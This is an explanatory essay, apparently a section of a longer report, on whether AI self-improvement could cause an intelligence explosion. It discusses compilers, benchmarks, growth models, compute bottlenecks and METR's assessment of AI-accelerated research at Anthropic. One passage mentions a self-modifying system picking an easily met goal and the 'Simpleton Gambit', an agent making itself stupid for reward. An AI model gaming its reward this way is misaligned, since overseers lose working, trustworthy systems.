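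The obstacle is serious only if improvement requires complete understanding, and AI developers improve their language models without it. They cannot explain in detail how a model produces an answer, but they change something, train a new model and measure whether it does better. An AI could do the same with a copy of itself, one part at a time. This method can fail if the AI measures too little. Yampolskiy notes that a change usually brings gains in some areas and losses in others, and a system that tests only for the gains may steadily get worse at everything else.

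Walsh's distinction is still sound, but his example is dated. A speech recogniser could not help write a learning algorithm. Today's language models write software, including the software that AI companies use in their research, so skill at a task and skill at improving AI now overlap. The two skills still differ, because a model can write excellent code but choose poorly which experiment to run next.

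### A compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out. An optimising compiler also rearranges the instructions so that the program runs faster. Since a compiler is a program too, engineers can make it faster by having it compile its own code, which looks like self-improvement.

Suppose engineers write a new compiler that makes programs run twice as fast, and first compile it with an old one. This slow version takes ten minutes to compile its own source code, and produces a fast version that can do the same job in five. When the fast version compiles the source code, it produces an exact copy of itself, which is no faster, because both versions follow the same rules and so turn the same source code into the same program. The engineers who build GCC, a widely used compiler, use this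 fact to test it. They have it compile itself repeatedly and check that the last two results match.

A more promising compiler would search for improvements until its time ran out, so a faster version would find more. If it gains 20 per cent in the first round, and its total gain is always proportional to the amount of searching, the total rises to 24 per cent in the second round and 24.8 per cent in the third. It never passes 25 per cent, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before.

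Yudkowsky agrees with Chiang about compilers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he compared a self-compiling compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays every year. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. Someone who instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest increases their capital by 4 per cent a year and doubles it in about 18 years. An intelligence explosion needs the equivalent of reinvestment. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with a definition that makes this explicit, under which recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, and better task performance is not enough.

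A compiler cannot meet that definition because it must preserve what a program does and can apply only a fixed set of optimizations. An AI that could change its own training data, its architecture and the goals of its search would have neither restriction, though each of these changes has its own difficulties.

The training data is the easiest thing to change, and developers already do this in mathematics when they train a model on its own checked solutions. The improved model can then solve problems that the earlier one could not, whereas the second compiler produces exactly what the first one did. But much of this improvement depends on the check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that generating more samples from a model does not by itself define what would make its successor better. Without a check, a model trained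 on its own output can drift, and not necessarily towards the truth. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that AI models have so far improved only with outside input such as training data.

Changing a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts and connections, can let a successor learn more from the same data. This is like adding new tricks to the compiler, and it could become a sustained loop if each successor were better at finding good architectures. But someone has to train a model to find out whether a new architecture works, so the loop can't run faster than those experiments.

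Changing the goals of the search gives a system the most freedom and the most ways to go wrong. A different measure of success can sometimes help a search that is stuck, but a system that chooses its own measure can also choose one that is easy to meet. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper describes a scenario that the researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent makes itself stupid in exchange for a large enough reward.

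EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, shows that being able to modify itself is not enough for a program to keep improving. It worked with rules of thumb and could modify both those rules and the rules it used for modifying them. With Lenat's help in weeding out bad rules, it designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game Traveller. Its improvements then led to fewer and fewer new ones, and Lenat could not get it to go further. EURISKO changed far more of itself than any compiler does, but it had no general way to tell which changes were worth trying. Today's language models contain much more knowledge of programming and mathematics, so EURISKO's failure is only weak evidence about them.

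The compiler example shows that software which works on itself does not automatically keep getting better, but not that an AI would stop as early as a compiler does. Yudkowsky's test for a sustained loop is to imagine a sudden gain and ask whether later progress speeds up. In 2008 he guessed that computers from ten years in the future would barely help chip designers, perhaps shortening the doubling time of chips from 18 months to 17. One commenter objected that designers need powerful computers to simulate new chips. But Yudkowsky estimated that if the designers were software running on those chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. AI research is somewhere between these two cases, because people still do part of it.

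### Fast dogs, thresholds and impossible problems

In 2016 Walsh expected AI to surpass humans in 30 or 40 years, but he denies that its intelligence will then grow exponentially. One of his arguments, adapted from an example of Vinge's, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker added that being able to imagine a singularity does not make it likely, and gave domed cities and commuting by jet pack as examples of imagined futures that never came.

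This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but a weaker one to Good, whose machine designs better machines as well as faster ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters the dog example by citing Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could develop more powerful mental representations than ours, and so surpass humans in the quality of its thought. Speed can also make up for a lack of insight when a machine can check its answers. The chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov in 1997 with little that anyone would call understanding.

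Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, doubted that software could keep up with hardware. In his 2000 essay "One-Half of a Manifesto", he complained that programs were getting slower and more bloated as computers got faster, and that people who expected a singularity ignored this. His complaint still applies to many office programs, but not to machine learning, where developers have repeatedly found ways to get the same performance from much less computing. Lanier has also objected to talk of technology creating itself, because he thinks it hides the people who make it. Chollet and Chiang share some of that concern, which remains reasonable as long as humans decide what AI companies build.

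Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they had believed, and human intelligence varies widely, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to be cleverer than the average person or the cleverest one. He adds that the usual defence is circular. People who say that humans are the only animals clever enough to design new minds are assuming that humans are clever enough to start an explosion, which is what they need to prove.

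Walsh is right that nothing magical happens at the human level, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require it. It depends on AI becoming able to automate AI research. That might take less than general human ability, or more than any one person's ability if the work requires a large team. Walsh also accepts that there could be a tipping point somewhere.

His remaining arguments are that physical laws restrict any machine and that intelligence may also have limits of its own. He compares these to Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that humans can maintain. Samantha, who loves 641 people, far exceeds that number. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, or that the limit is far above it.

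No amount of intelligence can solve some problems. For example, no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved but take impossibly long. A computer that looks for the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every order must examine about 2.4 billion billion possibilities. A computer a million times as fast could manage only 24 cities in the same time. Walsh concedes that approximate methods often work well in practice, and they do find good routes through thousands of cities. Humans face the same mathematical limits, yet they became much more capable than chimpanzees. These limits rule out an omniscient machine, but a superhuman one could stay well within them.

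It would matter more if designing better minds were itself one of the hard problems. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares it with chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If a machine's rate of improvement depended on the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 on some scale would improve only six times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. Its intelligence would then grow barely faster than in a straight line. The author finds it very plausible that machine design is like this but says that nobody can know for sure. An intelligence explosion therefore remains possible, but Good was not justified in saying that it would "unquestionably" happen.

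The same considerations can lead careful people to different conclusions. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched all six of Walsh's arguments with similar ones he had published a year before Walsh, but still leaned towards expecting a singularity. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics and thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will go, but not on the direction. That describes Walsh's position well, but not what Chollet wrote in 2017, because Chollet denied that AI would ever be able to design AI greater than itself.

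### Tests of novel reasoning

Chollet's description of AI as extremely specialised was accurate in 2017. Two years later he published a test of the ability he thought machines lacked, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge, and memorising old ones does not help much with new ones. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of them.

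Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Programs that can run offline have reached similar scores on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25 per cent on the test's private puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

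ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that humans solved all of them, while every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. The scoring is strict, because the standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model that needs ten times as many actions as that person gets 1 per cent. By July, Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human standard would get the same score.

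Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. Williams writes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with good records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. He also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied for more than 160 years, and that others have independently verified the proof. Such results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is confined to narrow tasks. They fit Chollet's view of civilisation better, since a person and a machine worked together on the proof.

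The ARC scores may overstate the gains in generality. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular kind of puzzle, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

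The scores also depend on the settings and tools a model is given, as Chollet would expect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were general-purpose and available to every user. Tools built for one particular game don't meet that standard. With one such tool, the older model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the tool's builders knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

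None of these tests can detect an intelligence explosion. Scores cannot rise above 100 per cent, so they must level off even if ability keeps growing. And a jump from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months looks the same whether human engineers, larger training budgets or earlier AI models caused it. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to measure how much of the work on each new model earlier models did, and whether their help made it arrive sooner.

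## Diminishing returns: when self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

An AI that can improve its own software may still find each improvement harder than the last. An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Economists studied this problem in farming and chip-making long before large language models existed, and their standard model gives a precise condition for an explosion.

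### A growth law for software

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that can be applied to software as follows:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which S rises in a year, so a constant growth rate means exponential growth. The constant c sets the overall pace.

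The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team that doubles the efficiency of its software will then improve it at half the old rate. Paul Allen's complexity brake amounts to the claim that β is large.

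While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers the developers hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, E rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of S takes six months.

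| λ − β | Example | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 0.5, r = 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 0 | λ = 1, β = 1, r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.5 | λ = 1, β = 1.5, r = 0.67 | 8.5 months | 11 years | 37 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the top row, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so an infinite series of doublings would take only about 20 months in total, and S grows without limit as that time approaches. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

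Whether growth speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last and S diverges after almost four years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and still disagree about whether governments would have time to react.

The step from S to E also rests on an assumption about what better software does, since it can make AI researchers cheaper to run or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these effects separately, with greater efficiency giving more AI research per unit of computing and greater capability shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters most when some human work remains. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, no number of AI copies can make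 research more than ten times as fast. More capable AI that cuts the human share to a twentieth raises that limit to twenty times.

### Why a real process stops before infinity

The tenth doubling in the top row takes eight days, much less than developers now need to train a large model. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first six doublings go as before, the other four take a month each, and S still grows a thousandfold in 22 months. A minimum of three months delays this to 34 months. Any minimum doubling time keeps S from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the minimum has to be fairly long to prevent a very fast rise.

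Growth can also accelerate for ever without becoming infinite at any date. Ord describes this class of curves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and thinks other researchers have neglected it. Kurzweil's 2001 double exponential is an example.

Software also has limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

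A part of a system that AI can't improve can limit the gains from improving the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing from 100 units to 50.5. The whole system becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on the same process adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to help with the other process.

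How far software can improve before reaching its limits therefore matters as much as r. If it could improve only fourfold, even an r of 2 would produce a burst lasting less than a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, account for both the distance to these limits and the initial speed-up from automating AI research. They put the chance of squeezing more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of squeezing in more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

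### Estimating the returns to research

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. But nobody records either quantity directly, so researchers have to estimate both.

In the best-known work on the subject, a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. They compared the growth of crop yields, chip density and other measures with the number of researchers working on each. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years.

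Sceptics often cite this paper against an intelligence explosion, but its figures for chips also support the other side. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was about 5. Ideas got harder to find, but each one raised density so much that r stayed far above 1. There was no explosion because engineers did the research, and denser chips did not produce more engineers. For the whole American economy, the paper's figures imply an r of only about a third.

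Progress can also speed up even as each improvement takes more total work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the examples of printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating others' work. Progress accelerates if such gains outweigh the extra effort each new idea takes.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI applied this approach to software in 2024. They compared improvements in various programs with estimates of the effort behind them, using several statistical methods because the data were poor. They estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In both fields β was above zero, so a fixed number of human researchers would have made slower and slower progress.

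In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these results to ask what would happen after AI fully automated AI research. They judged that r could well be above 1 and that a software-driven explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden later used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Both papers draw heavily on Epoch's estimates, so their agreement adds little independent support.

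| Estimate | r |
|---|---|
| American economy, from Bloom and his co-authors | about 0.3 |
| Chess program Stockfish, from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | about 0.8 |
| AI software, from Davidson and Houlden | 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 as the central value |
| Computer vision, from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | about 1.4 |
| Computer chips, calculated from Bloom's figures | about 5 |

Estimates of r for AI lie on both sides of 1, like those that Chan and colleagues used. Better data on the past might narrow the range, but past values of r may not hold in future. Researchers usually make the easier improvements first, so returns may fall as those run out.

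The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows what late-stage research can look like. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, interviewed two of them and estimated that a further gain of one per cent takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and the models made only small contributions.

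Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches soon picks them clean. A taller robot would then start a new burst of picking, so what matters most is how much taller each generation is than the last. The speedrun is a hard test because people had already spent years finding the easy improvements, while a company's newest methods may have far more of them left.

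### Experiments need chips

The growth law represents research effort as a single quantity and leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments, which would slow even Patel's tireless researchers. A fixed number of chips would slow research less if careful thought could replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, thinking and computing are substitutes, and a laboratory short of chips can compensate by designing better experiments and running fewer. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion on fixed hardware would require in each case.

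| Computing and thinking | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| In between (σ exactly 1) | r times the share of thinking in research is above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle case, if thinking and computing each account for half of research, r has to be above 2. The bottom case is the most demanding because it requires ideas to get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

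Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee. These companies did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips would not rule out an explosion.

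They then tried a second version of the model. The largest AI models have kept growing, and researchers may need to test ideas on models close to that size. This version therefore counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its main models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

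The contradiction comes from the choice of model, and sampling error alone does not explain it. Even with the larger of the two error margins that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, σ stays above 1 in the first version and below 1 in the second. Their 27 yearly observations from four companies are not enough to determine which model is right. They note that the first version uses better data, but also that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its result.

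The second estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, even though they want to measure that number's effect. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of their equation, which partly explains its very close fit. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would not distort the result if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

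A bottleneck also need not limit research immediately. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, suppose thinking and computing each account for half of research today. If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking would at most double total research effort. If σ is 0.8, it could raise effort 16-fold before the lack of chips prevented further gains. In both cases the acceleration eventually ends, but a 16-fold increase in research effort could still bring several years of progress in a few months.

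Better research might also loosen the limit. If developers can predict how a method will perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage of this kind does not affect the conditions in the table, but AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions would, because they could run more and more experiments on the same chips.

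Training runs can be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm helps only up to a level set by the computing power behind the model. With 10 units of computing power, improving the algorithm from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. An AI might then invent better algorithms that wouldn't help until someone built more chips.

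### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Philosophical Studies, 2024) uses diminishing returns as part of a broader argument against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human. He thinks that this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence it needs.

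Thorstad argues from Bloom's findings that researchers must work harder for each successive improvement. But in the growth law, β already represents this difficulty, and growth still accelerates when λ is larger than β. Thorstad would be right to ask for evidence that λ is larger, because neither Good nor Chalmers offered any. Most of the estimates of r for AI software appeared after he first circulated his paper in 2022, and they don't settle the question.

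Like Chollet, he also points to bottlenecks, in his case the raw materials, energy and expensive factories needed to make chips. Defenders answer that a software explosion could use existing chips, so it wouldn't need new factories. But experiments also need chips, so whether this answer works depends on σ.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvements in performance at chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. This objection resembles the Princeton post's comparison of machine design with chess.

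The strength of this argument, like that of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, depends on the scale used. In chess's Elo system, a player with a lead of 400 rating points can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with a lead of 800 can expect to score a hundred. A program that gains 400 rating points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. An intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research a system can do, which neither scale measures.

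Thorstad then turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is roughly the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, since a machine could improve quickly by adding hardware or reading everything on the internet. Thorstad objects that such gains run out. A machine can't repeat the gain from first reading the internet, and an explosion needs recalcitrance to stay low through many rounds of improvement.

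This is a strong objection to the singularity hypothesis, but a weaker one to the possibility of a shorter explosion that raises research effort tenfold and then stalls. Thorstad could accept that such a burst is possible and still reject the hypothesis, though that might not reassure people living through the burst.

### Before AI does all the research

In the table of three growth rates, AI already does all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists ask in their September 2026 paper whether a loop that still includes people is strong enough to sustain itself. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it for anything from the slightest feedback to full automation. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips, do not grow.

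Their condition is that research must have high returns, better software must make AI more capable, and more capable AI must add to research effort. The strength of this loop is the product of the three effects and has to be greater than 1, so a weak effect can cancel a strong one.

They use an r of 1. They estimate that software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing for research. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, and their figures imply that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for progress to sustain itself, which is about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

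They have almost no direct evidence on how much effort each point adds, so they make a rough calculation from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, research effort rises by a little less than half each time software efficiency doubles, and the loop is a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be.

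The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. But the effect seems to be growing, since recent models help researchers far more than the earliest ones did, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest point.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Their survey includes a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. The threshold would rise instead if effort has grown faster than they assumed. They mention an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A single disputed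 input can therefore reverse the conclusion. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still make a large difference. With the 9 per cent figure, each gain in software produces another about 0.56 times as large, and the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original gain. If developers kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, but progress would fade if they stopped adding them.

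### The rising price of progress

AI developers might have to stop adding resources at some point, because they cannot keep increasing spending as fast as they do now. A research budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would exceed the annual output of the whole world within seven years. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who wrote about the intelligence explosion in autumn 2026, base their case mainly on cost. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

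Their finding weakens the claim that the recent acceleration proves the loop already sustains itself, because growing budgets could explain much of it. But it does not show that the loop will stay weak. Chip progress also became more expensive for decades, even with an r of about 5. If AI researchers become cheaper faster than ideas become harder to find, the cost of each improvement could start to fall. Spending figures from years when people still did most of the research cannot show whether that will happen.

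Higher spending can also be part of a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and these make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop and the research loop can together offset diminishing returns, even when neither is strong enough to sustain growth alone. The economic loop would also relieve the shortage of chips for experiments, but only as fast as companies could build factories and power stations.

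How much the economic loop adds depends on whether AI improves at work that people will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Research on algorithms gives quick and clear results, so AI could improve quickly at it but slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, compares this with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice, but would not find enough buyers.

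Economists call the slow steps in a process its weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still do other parts of the work themselves. He thinks AI may well raise economic growth above the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but he expects weak links to slow the change. In an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says that an AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

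Such delays have little direct effect on a software loop inside an AI company, which does not need a regulator's approval to test a training method. But they limit how quickly the company's customers can profit from better models, and so how much they will pay for them. An AI company whose software doubled in efficiency every few weeks could still wait years for the revenue to buy its next generation of chips.

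## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Economists had to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop from old data and rough surveys, because AI companies keep most figures about their research secret. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed many of its figures to METR, the outside organisation that had tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version.

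### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mainly for data analysis.

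Most of the team came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They based this judgement on many kinds of evidence, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement they could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both versions estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, as examiners do to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the two indices, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares too few tests and models with the public index for anyone to compare scores directly.

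Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of about twice.

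AI mostly helps as an assistant to human researchers. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The result is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that it can do the research alone.

### What the figure of 1.9 depends on

To measure an acceleration, an analyst has to choose when it began. An earlier analysis, from the time of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, shows how much this choice can matter. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same set of notes, gives three versions:

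| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last row is the least reliable. Opus 4.6 had come out only shortly before Mythos Preview, so the new trend covered very little time. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the available tests were too easy for it.

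The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes several new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

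The estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods of analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so comparisons with rival models would hide some of its progress. The first explanation would considerably weaken the central finding, but the published figures are not enough to determine which is right.

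The index also favours tasks with answers that a program can check. AI could be improving twice as fast at these tasks but more slowly at judging whether a research idea is worth a year's work. METR lists this bias among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with signs that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But it also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful models became.

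### The evidence Anthropic removed

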